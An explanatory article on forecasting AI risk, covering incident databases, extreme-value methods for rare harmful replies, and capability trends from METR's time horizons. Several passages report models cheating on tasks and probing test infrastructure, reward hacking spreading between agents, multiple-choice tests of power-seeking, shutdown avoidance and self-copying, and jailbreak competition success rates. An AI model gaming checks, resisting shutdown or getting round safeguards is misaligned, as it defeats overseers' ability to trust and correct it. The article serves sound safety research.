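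Reporting delays also make recent incident counts too low. In the sample of self-driving incidents, the average delay was 170 days. If every report arrived that late and the true rate doubled every four months, the newest reports would reflect a rate 38% as high as today's. Abraham and colleagues adjust the counts for recent months upward to allow for late reports. After 2021, deepfake incidents typically reached the press within a day, so those counts need much less adjustment.

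Few forecasts of incident counts have been published, and scores for them are even harder to find. Good Judgment's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026) asked a crowd of forecasters how many health-sector entries the OECD's monitor would record from February to May 2026. The monitor recorded 59 in those months of 2024 and 103 in 2025, and the same growth rate would have given about 180 in 2026. The crowd gave a 7% probability to a count between 75 and 104, 72.5% to a count between 105 and 134, and 2% to 165 or more, so it expected some growth but much less than in the previous year. These probabilities date from before the question closed, and they can be scored only against the OECD's chart as it stood once the May figures were complete.

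Abraham and colleagues forecast about 0.8 self-driving incidents a month from March 2025 to February 2026, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 2.5. They attribute the impossible negative values to using a model that is not designed for counts. For deepfakes, they averaged three models' forecasts to get 9.3 incidents a month, below the 13.2 a month the database had just recorded. The lowest of the three forecasts was 47% below the highest. They did not score either the self-driving or the deepfake forecast against actual incidents, but the period for the self-driving forecast has ended, so anyone could now check that one.

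A simple extrapolation would have predicted the 2025 total of reported AI incidents well. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) lists 233 incidents for 2024. Another year of 50% growth gives 350, which is within 4% of the 362 that the Stanford AI Index reported for 2025. One successful year is weak evidence, and editors may since have added more incidents to the 2025 total. More importantly, the extrapolation predicts the number of reports, so it could be right every year while harm per use rose or fell.

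### What river gauges have and AI records lack

A streamgauge measures the same river at the same place for decades, regardless of public interest in floods. The number of incidents in the AI Incident Database depends on what journalists cover, which articles volunteers submit, and how many old cases the editors have time to add. Any of these can change within a month. If a prolific contributor stops submitting, the count falls even if AI has become no safer.

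Continuity also depends on money. According to a post on its finances, the AI Incident Database needs lasting funding as well as project grants. It offers partner companies early access to the data and a say in how the database develops. These partnerships may keep the database running, but if they change what editors look for, they would break the series, as moving a gauge does.

New laws will make some reporting mandatory but won't create a public record. Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that the definition of a serious incident leaves out near misses. California's law on advanced AI requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It covers only a few companies and only very severe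 events. According to Mengesha and colleagues, neither law requires the reports to be published, so outsiders will still have to rely on the press.

Even a mandatory record needs an agreed unit. Flood records can use one number per year, the highest peak. For AI incidents, Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved both whether a recurring failure is one incident or many and how to count a single model's fault that harms people in thousands of separate deployments. If a company changed how it counted such faults from one year to the next, its total could rise a thousandfold from that change alone.

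AI analysts could use the existing records more safely by borrowing the idea of perception thresholds from hydrology. They would count only incidents that the press would almost certainly have reported in every year of the record, such as deaths in robotaxi crashes in the United States. The share of incidents reported would then be close to 1, and dividing robotaxi deaths by miles driven would give a usable estimate of deaths per mile. The sample would be very small, and the method works only for harms that people notice and blame on AI. Most harmful chatbot replies would fall below any such threshold.

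## Experiments that forecast rare AI behaviour from small samples

Before developers release a model, they can send it test queries and record its replies. But a safety test usually contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while people send widely used AI systems billions a day. If a model gives no harmful reply to 1,000 test queries, its true rate of harmful replies could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 (the upper 95% confidence limit). Over a billion queries, that rate would produce 3 million of them.

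A bigger test only partly solves the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a chat model that wrongly complies with one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably include none of these, but a deployment of ten billion would include about a hundred.

### Measuring how close a query comes to failure

A hydrologist can estimate a 1,000-year flood because smaller floods vary in size. An AI test that only records whether each reply is harmful has no such variation to work from when it finds no failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer measure called a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single reply to the query shows the behavior in question. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one query can get many different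 replies. A query that gets a harmful reply once in 1,000 tries is closer to failure than one that gets it once in a million, though a tester who tried each query once would probably see no harmful reply.

A tester can measure this probability by sending the same query many times and counting how often the behavior occurs. If the behavior is one exact sentence, the tester can use less compute by running the model once and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each word in that sentence, since the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. This shortcut misses replies that give the same information in other words.

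Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A probability of 0.1% has a score of −1.93, 1% has −1.53 and 50% has 0.37. The score has no upper or lower limit, so every point on a line drawn through the scores corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1.

The method assumes that the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution, which is the generalized extreme-value distribution with a shape of zero. The share S of queries that exceed a high score ψ is then

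ln S = a × ψ + b

The forecaster fits a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set S to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert that score back to a probability. A one-in-100,000 query is therefore like a 100,000-year flood, except that its return period is counted in queries instead of years.

Extreme-value theory allows other shapes besides the Gumbel. Jones and colleagues support their choice by comparing trying more queries to training a model, since both are kinds of search and a model's errors fall predictably as developers use more computing power to train it. The analogy is loose, so the case for the straight line depends on how accurate the line's forecasts are.

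### Extending the line

Suppose that in a test the riskiest 1% of queries have an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and the riskiest 0.1% have a probability of at least 1%. Between these two levels, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. A straight line implies that it falls by a third of its remaining value with each further tenfold increase in rarity.

| How rare the query is | −ln p | Elicitation probability | |
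|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% | forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 26% | forecast |

If the riskiest test query elicited the behaviour about 1% of the time, a developer should therefore expect the riskiest of a million deployment queries to elicit it about a quarter of the time. The same extrapolation gives the share of queries above any chosen threshold. In this example, about one query in 51,000 would elicit the behaviour more than 10% of the time.

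A line fitted to ten points is imprecise. If the tail is exactly straight, the standard error of a slope fitted to the k highest scores is about √(2/k) times the slope, or 45% when k is ten. A slope wrong by one standard error changes the forecast for the 1-in-100,000 query from 13% to about 7% or 35%.

A developer may care less about the single worst query than about the chance of at least one harmful reply in the whole deployment. The formula for the chance of a flood during a mortgage applies here, with queries in place of years. The result can be high even when each query looks safe. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.003%, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 95%.

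### How close the forecasts came

Jones and colleagues, most of them then at Anthropic, tested the method on the company's models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, a version of Claude with its refusals removed wrote 100,000 queries that sought instructions. The researchers divided these into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They fitted the line to each test set and compared its forecast with the elicitation probabilities in the deployment. For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal model, which uses all the test scores instead of the ten highest.

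| | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of the worst query that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Typical error for the worst query | factor of 47 | factor of 235 |
| Typical error for the share of queries above a threshold | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Typical error for the chance of any harmful reply | factor of 19 | factor of 330 |

The straight-line forecast for the worst query came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Its typical error was still a factor of 47, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The average absolute error was less than 0.02, so most of these misses involved tiny probabilities. The difference between one in a billion and one in a million hardly matters for a single query, but it is important to a company that answers billions of them.

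Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 cut the method's typical error for the worst query by a factor of almost five, but barely improved the log-normal forecasts.

Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence. In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers drew at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term anywhere in each one. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

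In another test, without attackers, the researchers generated 100,000 sets of instructions of the kind a business writes to turn a model into, say, a sales or medical assistant. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal. The advantage was much smaller when no test case had a probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18 respectively. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does when it can act.

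The models date from 2024 and are several generations old. The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. A forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would extrapolate over a millionfold increase, twice the study's range on a log scale.

### Cheaper ways to measure rare replies

The fixed sentences were a compromise, because drawing thousands of replies to every query takes a lot of computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did so in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* for 313 harmful requests and five models with downloadable weights. They recorded each model's most predictable reply to each request, then drew 10,000 random ones.

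| Model | Requests with a harmful reply: one try | Requests with a harmful reply: 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Two models that looked equally safe after one try, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, were ten percentage points apart after 10,000.

To avoid drawing so many replies, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it refuses less often, draw replies from this unsafe version, and weight each reply by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's. Suppose the unsafe version gives a certain harmful reply 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.001% of the time, so each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a harmful reply. In 500 replies, the unsafe version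 produces it about 50 times, which gives the correct estimate of 0.001%. The original model would produce it about once in 100,000 replies. In the experiments, this method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

They then asked whether these estimates could predict the risk of new queries. Grok-3, another AI model, rewrote 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, which gave 7,725 queries. Even these innocent changes of wording mattered a great deal. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability of a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19%. The researchers put a random 30% of the queries in a test set and the rest in a simulated deployment. If F is the share of test queries with a harm probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds the threshold is

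1 − Fⁿ

These predictions matched the deployment set well, but the test was easy. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and a random split almost certainly put rewrites of every request in both. The formula also gives a chance of zero for any threshold that no test query exceeded, the case the straight line was designed for. The experiment is good evidence for the more efficient estimator, but it does little to show that forecasting works.

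Angell and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by fitting the straight line to their own estimates instead of to the probabilities of fixed sentences. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes the same use for a different estimator. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt other sampling methods from statistical physics. These methods would make the points on the line more accurate, but they would not make it more likely that the line continues.

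### Kinds of query that the test set lacks

The straight line did worse in a newer test. Schwarzer and Niekum applied it to real chatbot users' prompts that WildChat, a public collection, marks as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's response began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose to show a large error, a line fitted to 250 prompts underestimated the highest probability among 2,050 others by a factor of about 60, although the second set was only about eight times as large.

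They trace the errors partly to chance, which affects which ten queries score highest. Under the usual way of assigning a rarity to each score, chance also pushes the forecast up on average, which may explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. The tail may also curve instead of following a line, which can push the forecast either way.

The third cause is a kind of query too rare to appear in the test, which always makes the forecast too low. Suppose one query in 100,000 uses an unusual format that gets a harmful reply 80% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of including one, while a deployment of a million would include about ten. For the worst of those million queries, the line in the worked example would forecast a 26% chance of a harmful reply rather than 80%. Fitting the curve more carefully would not help, because the test contains no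 information about the unusual format.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly divide a large set of training queries into a small test set and a large deployment set, measure the forecast error, and train the model to reduce it. They block changes that would make any query riskier. In a game in which a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also lowered the worst-case risk. On the real toxic prompts, a gentler version cut the error by a factor of only about 3. A developer would also need to check after each later update that the model's failures are still predictable.

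### What the forecast holds fixed

All these forecasts assume stationarity. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The model must also stay the same, since an elicitation probability describes one query sent to one model. They met both conditions in their experiments by drawing the test and deployment queries from one pool and sending them to one model. They note that a developer could collect realistic queries from a beta test, but concede that this "does not handle temporal shifts".

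New users can change the distribution of queries while the model stays the same. Suppose a product launches in a new market and the riskiest queries become ten times as common. Every forecast in the worked example then moves up one row, and the elicitation probability of the worst of 10,000 queries rises from 4.6% to 13%. The wording effect that Angell and colleagues found suggests that even users who want the same things could change the risk by phrasing their queries differently.

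*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates in stages how often a model produces extremely long or repetitive replies. The first stage might find the reply length that 10% of random prompts exceed. The second would then generate new prompts similar to those and find the length that 10% of the new prompts exceed. Four stages reach events with a probability of one in 10,000, and the researchers needed as few as 200 replies. The method requires no access to a model's internals, so it also worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The estimates showed a similar dependence on the queries, varying substantially with the source of the prompts as well as with the model. Eshra and colleagues warn against treating them as estimates of what happens in deployment.

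Attackers change the distribution of queries on purpose. In the worked example, about one query in a deployment of 100,000 has an elicitation probability of 13%, so it produces 0.13 harmful replies on average. If its sender notices that it sometimes works and 1,000 people copy it, they get about 130 harmful replies. The forecast of the worst query would still be correct, but the harm would be a thousand times larger because people chose that query deliberately.

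Attackers can succeed by trying many times, even if they learn nothing between attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* describes a public competition in November 2026 in which participants tried to break the safeguards of 24 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the hardest model to 11.4% for the easiest. At 0.3%, about 230 independent attempts give an even chance of at least one success.

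Developers patch failures by changing the model or its instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks, with increasingly stern instructions not to cheat. The sternest instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. The kind of cheating also changed, from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure. A line fitted before such a patch may therefore describe failures that are no longer the ones that matter. A developer who tests the patch only on the queries that prompted it will also overestimate the improvement, because attackers will switch to other queries.

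The formula for the chance of any harmful reply is also weak because it treats replies as independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on 20,111 AI agents that could see one another's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated, including agents of a kind that rarely cheated alone. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A rate measured on isolated agents would badly underestimate cheating in such a network.

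### One model's rate as a guide to another's

Figures published in December 2026 by Gray Swan, a security company that also sells private tests to AI developers, show how risky it is to use an old model's failure rate for a new model until better data arrive. Gray Swan gave 20 current models 25 ordinary tasks in which an agent could cheat, for example by tampering with the scoring. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists results that are missing from the front page of Gray Swan's tracker.

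| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate in the table is nearly 80 times the lowest. Knowing the developer helps, since the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but not enough to forecast a model's rate. A forecast for Claude Opus 5.5 based on Claude Opus 5's rate would have been 3.4 times the measured rate. The confidence interval for the newer model, 1.2% to 7.8%, lies entirely below the older model's rate. The rates of Google's two Gemini 4 models differ by a factor of more than two, although Gray Swan's reports on them are dated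 six days apart.

These are average rates over a fixed set of tasks, which are much easier to measure than the worst query in a million. If models differ this much on average, a developer has little reason to expect their tails to match. A low cheating rate also poorly predicts other kinds of failure. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on a test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

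### Refitting on fresh queries

Jones and colleagues suggest running the forecast continuously during deployment, which would make it less vulnerable to such shifts. A developer could apply the updated stationary model by taking 1,000 random queries from each week's traffic, estimating their elicitation probabilities and refitting the line.

Each new sample would also test the old line. In the worked example, the line predicts that one query in 100,000 has an elicitation probability above 13%, so a sample of 1,000 has a 1% chance of containing one. If one appears, the developer should suspect that the users or the model have changed, or that the line was wrong from the start. False alarms would occur more than 1% of the time, because the line is uncertain.

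Refitting the line every week leaves only ten points per fit. Pooling four weeks and using the 40 highest scores cuts the standard error of the slope from 45% to 22%. But if the developer patched the model two weeks ago, half of the pooled data come from a model that nobody uses any more. Choosing how many months of incidents to count involves the same trade-off.

Drawing 100 replies to each of 1,000 queries every week takes 100,000 replies, a tiny fraction of a popular product's traffic, and importance sampling would reduce the number further. Rare attacks are harder to catch, because a random sample will usually miss them. A developer with a filter that flags one query in 1,000 as suspicious could take half the sample from the flagged queries and give each one less weight in the fit, so that together they still count for only a thousandth of the traffic. This helps only with attacks that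 the filter flags.

A developer can separate the effect of a new model from the effect of a change in users' queries, whereas hydrologists struggle to separate the corresponding causes of change in a river. Sending last month's queries to both the old and new models shows the effect of the release, and sending last month's and this month's queries to the same model shows the effect of the change in queries. The developer can compare the models before release, but this will probably understate the new model's risk, because attackers wrote last month's attacks to defeat the old model and have not yet had a chance to study the new one.

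## AI capability trends and sudden jumps

A new release may change what a model can do as well as how often it misbehaves, and past queries do not reveal abilities that nobody has asked it to use. Forecasters therefore track capability directly. Their most widely used measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task.

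### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. For each model, METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

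METR also reports an 80% horizon. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the tasks that the best models complete half the time today are ones that models two doublings later will complete 80% of the time. Two doublings are a factor of four, and a logistic curve with that gap has a simple form:

chance of success = h / (h + t)

where h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of the task. A model with a one-hour horizon would complete 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. A task that a model now completes half the time would reach 99% only after 6.6 doublings. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks, all of them very short.

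A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, because each is self-contained and a computer can check the answer.

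### The doubling time and its error bars

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), measured 11 leading models released between 2019 and 2025 and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months. If that pace continued, AI would complete month-long software tasks (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2030, or by early 2027 if the faster pace of 2024–2025 held.

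The faster pace held up. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, by the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025), put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a later reanalysis, estimates 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's own recent figure. *WeirdML Time Horizons* reports a similar doubling time of 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8) on a separate benchmark in which models get five attempts to submit working code.

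METR's time horizons are much less certain than the rate at which they double. METR treats each human completion time as exact, although it may come from a few attempts or from an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included that uncertainty in the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. That error would shift a forecast of when a model will reach a given horizon by only about five months, since 2.3 is 1.2 doublings. METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, an untested bias that could change the doubling time too.

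The shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its task set, which cut the upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had to estimate the rest. The next month, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger set as nearly saturated. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, that interval covers almost 16 months of progress. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

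Estimating a model's time horizon near the top of the task set is like estimating a 100-year flood from a short record, because the answer depends on the few tasks that the model still fails. METR responded by finding longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the update in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes the update as showing that progress remains exponential on some measures, while models are weaker at work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

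### Breaks in the trend

People use the word "jump" for three things that call for different responses. The trend itself may break, in which case old data become misleading and the forecaster has to refit the trend. A smooth trend may cross a level at which something important becomes possible. Or the scoring method may make steady progress look sudden.

The best evidence of a break comes from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. METR's series also sped up, by 40%, but Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates that change to October 2024. The tests estimate a single date for each change, although Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* acknowledges that a real acceleration may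 be more gradual. As with the March 2022 shift in deepfake incidents, the tests also used data from after each change to date it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests predictions on later data, as hydrologists do when they hold back part of a flood record. It fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a finite date, to the early data for each of four measures. It scored their predictions on later data, then added one observation and repeated the process. On three measures (Epoch's index, METR's horizon on a logarithmic scale and a set of mathematics tests), the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, an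 index built from WeirdML, a single straight line did best, though the benchmark had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

This is good evidence that progress sped up in mathematics and programming. It is weaker evidence about other work, because computers can check answers in those two fields and developers train heavily on such tasks. It also gives no advance warning, because nobody could fit the second line until several reasoning models existed. Developers began using more computing power per answer and more trial-and-error training in the same few months, so the data can't show which change caused the acceleration.

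A second break may have come in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company. Its main estimate, as reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the figure.

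Part of the doubling may be a one-time jump. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and suspected a large jump with Claude Mythos, a bigger model than its predecessors, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. METR had rejected a jump as the whole explanation, but a jump plus a steeper slope fits the data quite well.

A one-time jump and a change in slope affect forecasts differently. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year. A jump of 5 points brings every later milestone forward by four months. If the slope doubles instead, a milestone 15 points away arrives six months early, and one 45 points away arrives 18 months early.

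### Smooth progress across a line that matters

Even if progress never speeds up, its results can arrive suddenly. Suppose a problem would take an expert 500 hours, and models now have a 12-hour horizon that doubles every 4.3 months. If the formula for the chance of success holds for such long tasks, the chance is 2% today, 14% after a year and 53% after two. Someone who tries the problem with each new model sees a string of failures and then a solution, even though the horizon kept doubling at the same rate.

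HAWK, a candidate US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures, had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic (2026), in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halved the scheme's key strength, after 60 hours of work by the model and about $100,000 in usage costs. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). A count of successful AI attacks on HAWK would have stayed at zero until shortly before the scheme was withdrawn. If dprkay is right about Mythos, though, a break in the trend may have made the attack happen sooner.

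Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold, which the company meets when its overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research and AI is plausibly the cause. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. The estimated speedup is 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3, so it is too uncertain to show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. A policy that takes effect at a fixed threshold needs a rule for such cases, for example that the company acts once the upper end of the range crosses the threshold.

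### Jumps that the scoring creates

In 2022 many researchers believed that AI abilities appeared without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On tests such as multi-digit arithmetic, scores stayed near zero as models grew and then rose steeply, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from small models.

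Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that much of the apparent suddenness of AI capability gains came from the scoring. Suppose a test gives credit for a ten-symbol answer only if every symbol is right, and each symbol is right with the same independent probability. The chance of getting credit is that probability raised to the tenth power, so steady improvement on each symbol can look like a sudden jump in the score.

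| Chance that each symbol is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A score that gives partial credit can rise steadily while an all-or-nothing score stays near zero and then rises suddenly. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same model outputs with partial credit, most of the sudden rises became gradual. On one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scores.

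Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that on some tasks models stayed at chance level until their general prediction error fell below a certain point, even when performance was measured with a continuous score. The choice of score therefore explains many of the early examples of sudden jumps, but not all of them.

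Partial credit helps forecasters because it shows progress before a model's first success. METR's time horizon can do something similar. Each task is pass or fail, but a curve fitted across tasks of many lengths can show progress on tasks that a model still usually fails. Elicitation probabilities can likewise show changes in the likelihood of harmful replies while those replies are still rare.

The time-horizon scale can still distort the apparent pace of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress would have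 seemed to speed up and then slow down as models crossed this range, even if their underlying ability had grown at a constant rate.

An all-or-nothing score sometimes reflects a real threshold rather than an artefact of measurement. A signature scheme is either safe enough to use or not, and a ten-step cyberattack that fails at step nine may do little damage. In such cases, testers should report both the steep scores in the right-hand column, which track the harm, and the gradual scores in the left-hand column, which can be used as a warning.

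### Why the pace matters for broken records

Climate scientists have studied a related surprise, events that beat the old record by a wide margin. *Increasing probability of record-shattering climate extremes* (Fischer, Sippel and Knutti, 2021) used climate simulations to estimate how often week-long heatwaves would exceed the previous record by at least three standard deviations. Under high emissions, such heatwaves were two to seven times as likely in 2021–2050 as in the three decades before, and three to 21 times as likely in 2051–2080 as in that same baseline period. Their probability depended on the rate of warming rather than the amount.

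The reason is that the old record comes from past years, and if warming is fast, most of those years had much less chance of producing extreme heat. Suppose that each year's highest temperature follows a Gumbel distribution with scale σ, and that its location rises as the climate warms. The chance that this year beats every earlier year by at least a margin m is

1 / (1 + S × e^(m/σ))

S is the sum of e^(−w/σ) over all earlier years, where w is the warming since each year. Without warming, S equals the number of earlier years. With fast warming, S is smaller because distant years add almost nothing to the sum. The table uses a scale σ of 1°C and a margin of 2°C.

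| Climate history | S | Chance this year of beating the record by at least 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years without warming | 50 | 0.27% |
| 50 years of warming at 0.05°C a year | 17.9 | 0.75% |
| 50 years of warming at 0.1°C a year | 9.4 | 1.4% |
| The same 50 years at 0.1°C a year, then 20 stable years | 29.4 | 0.46% |

In the last row, the climate is as hot as it has ever been, but the chance of a shattered record has fallen by two-thirds because the stable years have already set records that are hard to beat.

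The pace of AI progress has much the same effect. If the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, a model released two and a half months after the last record-holder should have a horizon about 1.5 times as long. If progress were twice as fast, the horizon would be 2.2 times as long. Whatever level AI has reached, faster progress means a bigger shock for defenders who prepared for the previous model, such as a bank that tested its systems against it. A slowdown would make each release less surprising, even if the models were extremely capable.

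The comparison with heatwaves is limited because a new capability persists. Developers also choose when to release models, so a company that withholds them for longer produces bigger public jumps at the same underlying pace. After six months of unreleased progress at the current doubling time, the next public model would have a time horizon 2.6 times as long as the last one's.

### How the forecasts fared

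Some published predictions about AI progress can now be scored. The most detailed set is in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year for this, though their median dates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own work and found that the numerical measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%.

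| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 85% | 74.5% | Too high |
| Score on the same test by the end of 2025 (survey of forecasters) | 88% | 81% | Too high |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2025 (*AI 2027*) | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly too low |
| Longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 (Cotra, January 2026) | 24 hours | About 12 hours within weeks | Probably too low |
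| AI speeds up progress by at least 1.7 times by November 2026 (AI Futures Project, August 2026) | Under 4% chance | Estimated at 1.7 times | Too low |

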